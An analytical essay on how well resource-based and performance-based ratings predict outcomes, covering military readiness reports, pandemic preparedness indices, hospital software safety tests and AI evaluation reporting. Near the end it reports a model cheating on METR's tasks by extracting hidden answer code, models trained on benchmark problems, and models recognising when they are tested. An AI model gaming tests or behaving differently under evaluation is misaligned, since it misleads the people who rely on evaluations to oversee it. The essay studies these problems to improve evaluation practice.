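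Money can distort a rating, much as the fear of a low grade can. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, earned fees that depended partly on how often the jets were fully mission capable. In 19 of 39 periods, the company and the government's programme office raised the recorded rate to allow for problems outside the company's control, such as delays caused by the military. GAO estimated that Lockheed would have earned roughly half as much without these adjustments. They may be fair to the company, but anyone planning a mission needs the unadjusted rate, because the jets were unavailable whoever was at fault.

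The Guard brigades' problem was partly that their training evaluations were too easy. Active Army observers evaluated each unit during its two weeks of annual training, and their report could be the only outside evidence a commander had for rating its training. In February 1991 GAO had criticised these evaluations for relying on limited observation of unrealistic exercises. Two infantry battalions did no tactical training at night, and another could not practise defence properly because it had no opposing force. The Department of Defense replied that its evaluation policies were already adequate, but GAO answered that units were not following them.

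One of the three brigades had repeatedly used the same outdated firing range, so its crews learned where the targets were and how far away. They got little practice at finding targets, which they would have to do in battle. An AI model that has trained on a benchmark's questions has a similar advantage on that benchmark.

The contrast between resource ratings and demonstrated performance is blurred here, because the brigades' training ratings already drew on observed performance, much of it from undemanding exercises. The Army's trainers gave much longer estimates, partly because they used results from the National Training Center, where units had to fight an opponent. Adding test results to a resource rating would therefore not have helped much unless the tests were realistic, which matters for what a performance-based report has to contain.

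### What SORTS was meant to measure

SORTS was designed to compare each unit's resources and training with the requirements of its wartime mission. Some critics fault it for not measuring overall military readiness, but it was not designed to measure that. Overall readiness also depends on whether forces from different services can work together and whether there are enough of them for the country's war plans. Trunkey notes that people sometimes read a C-rating as a forecast of how a unit would do on a different mission.

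This is a good answer to the complaint that a C-rating does not cover every mission a unit might receive, but it does not excuse the errors in the Guard brigades' reports. The brigades' commanders were estimating how long it would take to prepare for their own wartime missions, which are the kind SORTS covers, and their estimates were far too low. Using the worst of the four ratings as the overall score did not prevent this, because that rule cannot correct a training rating that is too high.

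SORTS is more useful for finding shortages than for showing that a unit can do its job. A low equipment rating prompts headquarters to look for what is missing, although the rating does not identify the item. It is also fairly strong evidence that the unit cannot do its job, since a battalion without working tanks cannot fight as a tank battalion. A high rating is much weaker evidence that the unit can, because soldiers may have all the equipment they need but be unable to repair it, supply it or fight together with it.

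## Pandemic preparedness scores and certified hospital software

Public health organisations rate countries' readiness for epidemics much as the US military rates its units, mainly by their resources and plans. COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, so researchers could compare these ratings with how countries fared.

### What the preparedness scores measure

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a US non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit developed it. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, explain that the developers asked 140 questions about each of 195 countries and turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The average score was 40.2. The United States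 came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom came second.

Five of the Index's six categories cover prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, the "risk environment", covers broader conditions such as political stability, inequality and government effectiveness.

Most of the Index's questions are about capacity, such as whether a country has an emergency plan, enough hospital beds or laboratories that can identify dangerous diseases. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) describes the Index as an inventory of resources and plans, not a forecast of how a country would respond in a crisis. Some items are closer to performance, including immunisation and whether officials have practised their response plans.

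A country may also have a capacity and not use it. Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining covid-19 performance* that the United States scored highly for training epidemiologists, but political interference prevented its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying that expertise to the pandemic.

The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary assessment that governments carry out with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, it assesses a country's capacity to follow the International Health Regulations, the rules for stopping diseases from spreading across borders. It covers 19 technical areas, and 96 countries had taken part when Haider and colleagues studied it. The WHO meant it to help countries track their own progress, but people have also used it to compare countries.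 Its scores correlated with the Index at 0.82, so the two ratings put countries in a similar order.

### Higher scores and more deaths

Haider and colleagues first checked whether well-prepared countries found their first COVID-19 case sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. The median time from 31 December 2019 to the first case was 26 days for countries in the Index's top group, 30 days for the middle group and 27 days for the bottom group, which contained only two countries. The expected number of infected air passengers from China predicted the timing much better than either preparedness score.

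These medians include only countries that had found a case, so they leave out any that missed their first infections altogether, which would be the worst failure of detection.

Surprisingly, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million people by 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. When Haider and colleagues accounted for other differences between countries, neither score significantly predicted deaths, but the share of people aged 65 or over did. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 10% more deaths.

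Baum and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.35 with death rates up to 19 October 2020. They suggest ten reasons for this, including political leadership, inequality within countries, weak social security and islands' ability to close their borders. Vietnam ranked only 50th on the Index but had few cases and deaths at that time. They credit this partly to a public health system that emphasises community responsibility.

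Some of the later evidence against the Index is weaker. *Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity* (2023) reports that each extra point was associated with about 157,000 more cases and 1,400 more deaths. These appear to be national totals, which depend heavily on population size. It also found that higher-scoring countries had vaccinated a larger share of their people.

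The relation between preparedness scores and death rates also depends on when it is measured. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger EU countries and the UK, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). The relation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). The virus may have reached well-connected, high-scoring countries first, before doctors had learned how to treat it. Vaccines could also explain some of the reversal, in which case the later result partly reflects which countries could get them quickly.

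### How poor death counts hide a real relation

Preparedness can affect both how many people die and how many of those deaths a country records. A country with good laboratories will identify more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it may appear to do worse than a country that rarely tests. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and older people are much more likely to die from the disease.

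In this invented example, two countries each have 10 million people. In the well-prepared country, 20% of people are over 65, and COVID-19 kills 1% of them and 0.05% of everyone else. In the poorly prepared country, 5% are over 65, but the death rate is 50% higher at every age. The well-prepared country records 75% of its COVID-19 deaths, and the other records 10%.

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
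|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 18,000 | about 1,460 |
| All COVID-19 deaths | 24,000 | 14,625 |
| Deaths expected for its population at the well-prepared country's death rates | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| All deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Recorded deaths make the well-prepared country look about 12 times worse. Counting every death reduces the difference to 1.6 times, but the well-prepared country still looks worse because it has four times as many old people. Only the last row, which adjusts for age, shows that the death rate was actually 50% higher in the poorly prepared country.

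The recording rates in this example are realistic. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9%. After adjusting for national income, a 10% higher score on the Index (44 instead of 40, for example) was associated with recording about an 11% larger share of deaths.

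They then made the corrections one at a time. The table gives the difference in death rates 300 days into each country's epidemic associated with a 10% higher score. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure of deaths | Global Health Security Index | Joint External Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +9% (−2 to +22) | +6% (−7 to +21) |
| Estimated total deaths | −1% (−11 to +10) | −8% (−19 to +5) |
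| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | −10% (−19 to 0) | −15% (−25 to −3) |

Both ratings appear to be associated with slightly more deaths before the corrections and with fewer after them. Most of the intervals include zero, so the individual estimates are uncertain, but each correction moves the estimates for both ratings in the same direction.

### The 2023 reanalysis

The 2023 study by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues covered 183 countries and two years of the pandemic. It used excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal, instead of reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess mortality does not depend on doctors diagnosing COVID-19. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington.

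To adjust for age, the researchers calculated a comparative mortality ratio for each country:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the US COVID-19 death rate for age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country being compared. The sum of uᵢpᵢ is the number of deaths that country would have had at US rates, so a ratio of 2 means it had twice that many. Using US rates made little difference, because ratios calculated from 21 other countries' death rates were almost perfectly correlated with these.

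Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the Index and excess mortality was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. After the adjustment, it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. The Index accounts for about 15% of the variation in adjusted mortality between countries. If both quantities followed bell-shaped distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen countries would have the lower mortality about 63% of the time.

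Wealth does not explain all of this. After adjusting for income per person, Ledesma and colleagues found that a score five points higher on the Index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower; the world average ratio was 1.79. The paper's abstract and results give slightly different confidence intervals, but both exclude zero.

The main analysis used the Index's 2021 edition, which came out during the pandemic rather than before it. The 2019 edition gave nearly identical results, so the analysis is still a fair test of prediction.

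The risk environment category, which least resembles a list of public health resources, predicted mortality much better than the whole Index did. Its correlation with mortality was −0.59, while those of the other five categories ranged from −0.21 to −0.34. Ledesma and colleagues think this category helps explain why the United States did poorly despite having the highest overall score. The country ranked 30th for risk environment among 57 high-income countries, and its states adopted different measures and gave the public mixed messages. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*, a news report on the study, 62 countries had lower mortality ratios than the United States.

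The "strong link" in that headline is overstated, because the result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths the researchers use. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, the relation disappeared. Only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

The estimates differ most where death records are poorest. In countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times the WHO's. Almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lacked adequate records, so all three organisations had to estimate deaths there with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the WHO and *The Economist* may rely too much on reported deaths, which can be far too low. A study in Zambia that tested people after death found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

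This is a good reason to distrust reported deaths, but it does not show that IHME's estimates are right. If IHME's model used variables similar to those in the Index, the model itself could have created some of the correlation. Several of the study's authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the Index. Still, the WHO and *Economist* estimates showed no relation rather than a reversed one, so the early finding that prepared countries did worse seems wrong. The size of any benefit from preparedness remains uncertain.

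### Islands and rich countries

Including islands weakens the overall relation. Researchers later analysed 49 island countries and territories separately from 145 others, again using modelled estimates of excess deaths. The correlation between the Index and age-adjusted mortality was −0.53 outside the islands, but only −0.17 among them, which was not statistically significant.

The islands scored slightly lower on average (35 compared with 39) but had far fewer excess deaths, about 59 per 100,000 people compared with 155. Many of them could keep the virus out by closing their borders, so their hospitals and laboratories mattered less. The Index gave no credit for this and instead gave higher marks to countries that had not recently restricted trade or travel because of disease. Outside the islands, higher marks on that item were associated with more deaths.

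*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided the problem of missing records by including only the 59 countries with complete monthly death counts. It compared deaths from 2020 to 2024 with each country's pre-pandemic trend. Higher preparedness scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association faded from 2022.

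The association also weakened when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. The narrower range of scores within each group explains only a little of this. The standard deviation was about 9 points within each group, and the published averages imply that it was no more than about 11 across all 59 countries. Jang and colleagues conclude that the Index mostly reflects broad differences between richer and poorer countries, such as the quality of their institutions.

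That conclusion may be too strong. Splitting 59 countries leaves few in each group, so a modest relation would be hard to detect. In 2024, Ledesma and colleagues divided countries into four income groups. In every group, a 10% higher score was associated with 9% to 22% fewer age-adjusted deaths. None of the four results was statistically significant by itself, and all used IHME's estimates. Jang and colleagues had better death records, but their sample contained few poor countries, where extra laboratories or trained staff might make the most difference.

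### What a preparedness score should predict

An international panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response concluded that preparedness measures needed a "fundamental reassessment" because they had failed to predict outcomes. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) disagree in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, arguing that the measures are meant to find gaps in a country's capacities so that governments and donors know what to fix. A country needs those capacities to respond well, but having them does not guarantee a good response.

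They accept that leadership and public trust affect outcomes, but countries can agree to build laboratories and write emergency plans, while they have no way to hold one another accountable for having good leaders. A score that included everything that affects outcomes might predict deaths better but be less useful for deciding what to build.

Stoto and colleagues also doubt that total deaths on one date are a fair measure of success. A country might do badly before vaccines arrive and well afterwards, or protect most of its population while neglecting the poor. Governments were also trying to limit damage to jobs and schools, which a death count doesn't measure. More generally, they think predictive validity is better suited to systems with fairly stable causes and effects, such as infection control in hospitals, than to a country's response to a new disease.

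This is a reasonable defence of the scores as lists of gaps, similar to the case for using military ratings to find shortages. But a list of gaps still relies on a prediction, because there is little point in filling a gap unless that will improve the response to a future outbreak. The claim that a capacity is necessary can also be tested, because countries without it should rarely do well. Many islands with low scores did well, so some capacities in the Index are evidently not necessary for a country that can keep a disease out.

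Preparedness scores may predict outcomes better in more ordinary outbreaks than in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found that the Joint External Evaluation had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes in 96 countries, but that higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Cholera and yellow fever are familiar diseases with established treatments or vaccines, so trained staff with good laboratories know how to respond to them. Wealth could also explain some of the association.

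### Certified software in hospitals

Researchers can test hospital software with drug orders they already know are dangerous, so they don't have to rely on uncertain death counts. In many hospitals, doctors order drugs through an electronic health record, the computer system that stores patients' medical information. The system can check each order against the patient's record and a database of drug facts, then warn the doctor about a problem such as an allergy. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* puts US federal spending on these records at more than $30 billion.

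Hospitals had to use certified software to qualify for the federal payments. An approved organisation certifies a product by checking that it has the required functions. For example, a tester might confirm that a doctor can enter a drug order and that the software can display an allergy warning. The certificate shows that the product can do these things, but not that a particular hospital has set it up to do them.

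Having the technology does seem to help on average. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 review, combined six studies of patients harmed by medication errors. Hospitals had about half as many such cases with computerised ordering as with paper. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after they changed systems, so other improvements made at the same time could explain some of the difference.

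An average benefit does not show which hospitals have safe systems. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* describes how the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings, tests the systems directly. The hospital sets up simulated patients in its own system, and someone enters test orders for them as a doctor would. For instance, an order for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, should produce a warning if the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy. The score reflects how many of the dangerous orders the system catches.

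*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed 8,657 of these results from US hospitals between 2009 and 2018, counting a hospital once for each year it took the test. The average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%, or about 1.3 points a year. In 2018, the average system still missed about a third of what the test covered. The figures describe only hospitals that chose to take the test, and these may pay more attention to drug safety than others.

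Scores varied considerably between vendors and between hospitals, partly because hospitals customise the software after they buy it. A hospital may switch off some warnings, change what triggers them or never finish setting them up, so hospitals with the same software can end up with different protections. An AI model's score can similarly depend on its harness.

The most recent evidence, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (January 2026), examined a vendor's drug database, which record systems use to decide when to warn a doctor. With every feature switched on, the product scored 94% on the Leapfrog test. The paper compares this score with those of hospitals that used the product and took the test between 2017 and 2019. For a rough sense of scale, 94% is 28 points above the 2018 average that Classen and colleagues found for hospitals with all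 kinds of software.

Not all of that 28-point gap comes from poor installation, since many of the hospitals in the national average used other products. Some hospitals use additional databases for certain warnings, which makes it harder to attribute a score to one vendor. It is also unclear whether every hospital should aim for 94%, because doctors who see too many warnings may start to dismiss them without reading them. A hospital could therefore raise its score by switching on every warning and make its patients less safe.

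The test scores appear to be related to harm. The 2026 paper cites earlier research in which each 5% increase in score was associated with 43% fewer preventable injuries from drugs. That figure is probably too high to apply to hospitals in general, because if it held for every 5-point improvement, the rise in the national average score between 2009 and 2018 would have cut these injuries by almost three-quarters. A hospital can reasonably treat a low score as a warning, but it should not use this estimate to calculate how many injuries a better score would prevent.

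### Two reasons a rating can fail

Much of the ratings' apparent failure in the COVID-19 studies came from the outcome data. When researchers changed how they counted deaths but kept the same scores, the relation between scores and deaths went from positive to absent or negative. Better death records alone would therefore help settle how well the Index predicts mortality.

Every hospital that buys the same version of a product gets the same certificate, so the certificate cannot explain any differences between those hospitals. This is the most extreme form of range restriction, and better outcome data would not fix it. Each hospital has to test its own installation, and test it again after changing the settings or updating the software.

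Both problems can affect the same rating. Countries used similar capacities very differently during the pandemic, and hospitals use the same software differently too. Judging hospitals by the number of drug errors they report would make those that search hardest look misleadingly dangerous, because they find the most errors. The Leapfrog test avoids this by using orders with known dangers instead of relying on hospitals to find their own errors.

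Reports of failures by AI systems could mislead people in the same way. A company that monitors its systems closely will find more failures than one that hardly checks. If companies with larger models also monitor them more closely, a comparison of training compute with reported failures could make larger models look less reliable than they are. Researchers would need to know how thoroughly each company looked for failures to tell whether compute is a poor predictor of reliability or the failure counts are skewed.

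## What a performance-based report has to contain

A hospital can test its software with a dangerous drug order because the testers know beforehand what the right response is. Tests of AI systems are often less clear. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observes that in many evaluations, the evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. A score from such an evaluation looks like demonstrated performance but gives readers little basis for prediction.

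AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes most of what a reader needs to interpret the model's results on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack.

### Tasks, conditions and standard

The Last Ones tests whether a model can explore a company's network and eventually take it over completely. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems once it is inside them, but AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. If the report left out these conditions, a reader might expect the model to be able to break into a bank.

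The standard for success matters as much as the conditions. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished. Counting only finished attacks would give Opus 4.6 a score of zero, even though it completed half the steps on average.

The report should also describe how serious the failures were. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, points out that a badly formatted answer and a deleted company database count as equal failures in ordinary accuracy scores. If the report compares the system with people, it needs to describe those people. Costa recommends stating their expertise and giving them the same tools and time as the AI system.

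### Version, configuration and elicitation

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved at a later stage. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete.

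A report that named only "Mythos Preview" could therefore refer to either of two checkpoints with different capabilities. Epoch AI says some sceptics played down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older Mythos Preview checkpoint and half as many as the newer one.

The report should also state the harness and run-time budget for the same reason, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A reader who knows this will treat the result as a minimum for systems with larger budgets.

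Evaluators should also describe their elicitation effort: which instructions and tools they tried, how long they spent, and whether the developer's safeguards were active. Otherwise a reader can't tell a weak model from one that the evaluators set up badly. However, if evaluators keep adjusting their instructions until the test score stops rising, the final setup may suit those questions better than new ones, so they need to report a score from tasks they did not use for tuning.

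The right amount of effort to put into testing depends on the decision the report will inform. Someone assessing the risk of misuse needs to try about as hard as a determined attacker would. A company choosing an office assistant learns more from testing a setup that its own staff could build and maintain.

### How many runs are enough

AISI's 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 look like a doubling, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

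(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is about 11% to 60%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more runs at the same success rate.

| Observed success rate | 10 runs | 40 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11–60% | 18–45% | 22–40% |
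| 60% | 31–83% | 45–74% | 50–69% |

The two checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

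A total failure is also easy to overinterpret. The Wilson interval for 0 of 10 runs from 0% to 28%, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Evaluators therefore need many more runs to rule out a dangerous ability than to show that it exists, because a single genuine success is enough to show it.

The same success rate can be alarming or useless, depending on how many of the attempts must succeed. An attacker whose model succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. A company that needs an agent to complete five jobs in a row would be disappointed even by a 90% success rate, because the agent would complete all five only 59% of the time.

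Repeating the same task also tells evaluators little about other tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on six of ten tasks and always fails on the other four. Running each task ten times gives 60 successes in 100 runs, and treating those runs as independent gives a confidence interval of 50–69%. But for predicting how the agent will do on new tasks of the same kind, the evidence is 6 successes in 10, and the interval is 31–83%.

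In a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty. They illustrate the approach with results for 22 AI models on three benchmarks and find that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which an average score does not. An agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails on a different 30% each time, because users can give those tasks to a person. In a study of 14 models, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. A higher score on a single run is therefore poor evidence that a newer model is more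 reliable.

### Independent checks and expiry

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the setup and which results to publish. An outside evaluator can reduce this problem, but only if readers know how independent the evaluator was. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change any of its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

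Outside evaluators can also share blind spots. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme. If that programme's tasks favour one kind of model, all 52 results could be wrong in the same direction. A second evaluator with different tasks would be a better check than more results from the first.

Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models for it. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. But outsiders have to trust NIST that the hidden questions are good.

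Finally, a result needs an expiry date. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints had the same name, so a buyer who relied on the first result might not have noticed that the system had changed. A new model version, a new harness, different tools or a much larger budget should trigger a new test. So should changes outside the system, such as a hospital adopting different drug guidelines. A fixed date is also useful because suppliers do not always announce changes, and a public test loses value as its questions enter training data.

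### Emadi's resource envelope

A list of requirements does not show how the items fit together. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, offers a framework for this, written for teams deciding whether to spend money on a larger model, more run-time computation or something else. It describes a system's expected performance as

Q = g(b, s; I)

where b stands for budgets, such as training compute, tokens and tool calls. The mechanisms, s, are the ways the system uses those budgets, including how it searches for answers, chooses between them and decides when to stop. I is the information the system can access. Emadi calls g the "capability surface". A resource-based capability report gives part of b and leaves out s and I, so two systems with the same rating can perform very differently.

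Emadi also distinguishes the performance of a tested procedure from the best performance possible within a budget. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents can make a particular team worse, but the best possible performance cannot fall if using the extra agents is optional. A bad result with more resources is therefore evidence against one way of using them, but does not prove that every other way would fail.

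The framework is most useful for spotting three mismatches between a published score and what a user will get. One is counting success before the system has chosen an answer. Suppose each answer a model generates has a 20% chance of being right, and a team can use 12 units of computation per question. Generating an answer takes 1 unit. One checker uses 0.1 units per answer and, if any of the answers are right, picks a right one 65% of the time. A better checker uses 0.8 units per answer and does so 95% of the time.

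| | Cheap checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 10 | 6 |
| Chance that at least one is right | 89% | 74% |
| Chance that the user receives a right answer | 58% | 70% |

Giving credit for any right answer would favour the cheap checker, but users would be better off with the other one. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so their scores need the same caution.

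Another mismatch arises when the tested system has information that a real one will not have, such as the answer key. The last arises when the report leaves out some of the resources used. Emadi examines an experiment by Snell and colleagues on mathematics problems, in which choosing a strategy to suit each question's difficulty achieved the same accuracy with up to four times less run-time computation. The main comparison used the answer key to judge difficulty, although Snell and colleagues also tested a version without it. Both versions needed 2,048 attempts at each question to estimate its difficulty, and the experiment did not count the computation these attempts used. That is eight times as many attempts as the largest search in the experiment, which used 256.

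Emadi proposes making such mismatches visible with a "resource envelope", a nine-field record that accompanies a score. The table shows an example for an invented agent that compares suppliers' invoices with a company's purchase orders. The last two rows are additions, because Emadi's fields do not cover who checked the result or when it expires.

| Field | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task and outcome | 200 past invoices, one run each: 172 right decisions (86%, interval 81–90%), 20 passed to a clerk, 8 wrong |
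| Development | Commercial model, version of 1 September; training compute unknown; 60 hours of staff time and 300 other invoices used to write the instructions |
| Run-time allowance | 60,000 tokens, 10 tool calls and 3 minutes per invoice |
| Run-time consumption | Median of 18,000 tokens and 40 seconds; average fee of $0.09; 6 invoices reached the time limit |
| Information access | Purchase orders and supplier records, but not the clerks' past decisions |
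| Mechanism | One agent looks up the order and compares the items and amounts |
| Selection and stopping | One decision per invoice; passes it to a clerk if a record is missing or time runs out |
| Accounting boundary | Includes model fees; excludes clerks' time and the 60 hours of preparation |
| Comparison protocol | A rival agent handled the same 200 invoices after the same preparation time |
| Checked by | The company's outside auditor, who reviewed all 200 decisions |
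| Lapses | After six months, or when the model, instructions or invoice format changes |

A salesperson could call this agent 96% accurate by counting only the 180 invoices it decided itself, but the envelope shows the buyer that it handled 86% of all the invoices correctly. The buyer can also check what information the agent had. The test used past invoices, whose purchase orders were probably all on file by the time of the test, so the agent may pass more cases to clerks when orders arrive late.

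The excluded costs could change the buyer's choice. Suppose the rival makes the same number of mistakes but costs $0.25 per invoice in fees and passes only 4 of the 200 to a clerk. Each case passed to a clerk costs $3 of the clerk's time, which adds $0.30 per invoice to the first agent's cost and $0.06 to the rival's, for totals of $0.39 and $0.31. Emadi's general rule is that the system with the lower reported cost remains cheaper only if its omitted costs exceed its rival's by no more than the reported saving. Here the reported saving is $0.16 and the difference in omitted costs is $0.24, so the rival is the better buy.

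The agent's training compute is unknown, so a resource-based report would be nearly empty, but the buyer does not need that figure for any of these calculations. Emadi's examples are also invented, and Emadi acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the envelope is useful enough to justify the work of filling it in.

### When performance tests mislead

Even a well-documented test can give a poor answer. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

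| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

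Each of the three ways of scoring cheating can bias the estimate of a model's ability. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, of which 8 succeed without cheating, 6 fail and 6 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators exclude the attempts that involve cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding those attempts may overestimate the model if it cheats mostly on tasks that are hard for it.

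METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate.

#### Faulty questions

The questions themselves can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, which experts had already screened in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that weren't in the problem description, such as a particular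 function name. Others checked for additional features that the description didn't include.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish between leading models.

OpenAI also found evidence that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original human solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone, and while working on one it recalled when a later version of the software had added the required feature. Because faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, a score of 80% could reflect quite different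 combinations of skill, faulty tests and prior exposure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. By then, the best models had reached 80.3%. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones, some of which had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass.

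#### Models that recognise tests

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the system will behave the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues examined whether models can tell the difference between tests and real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

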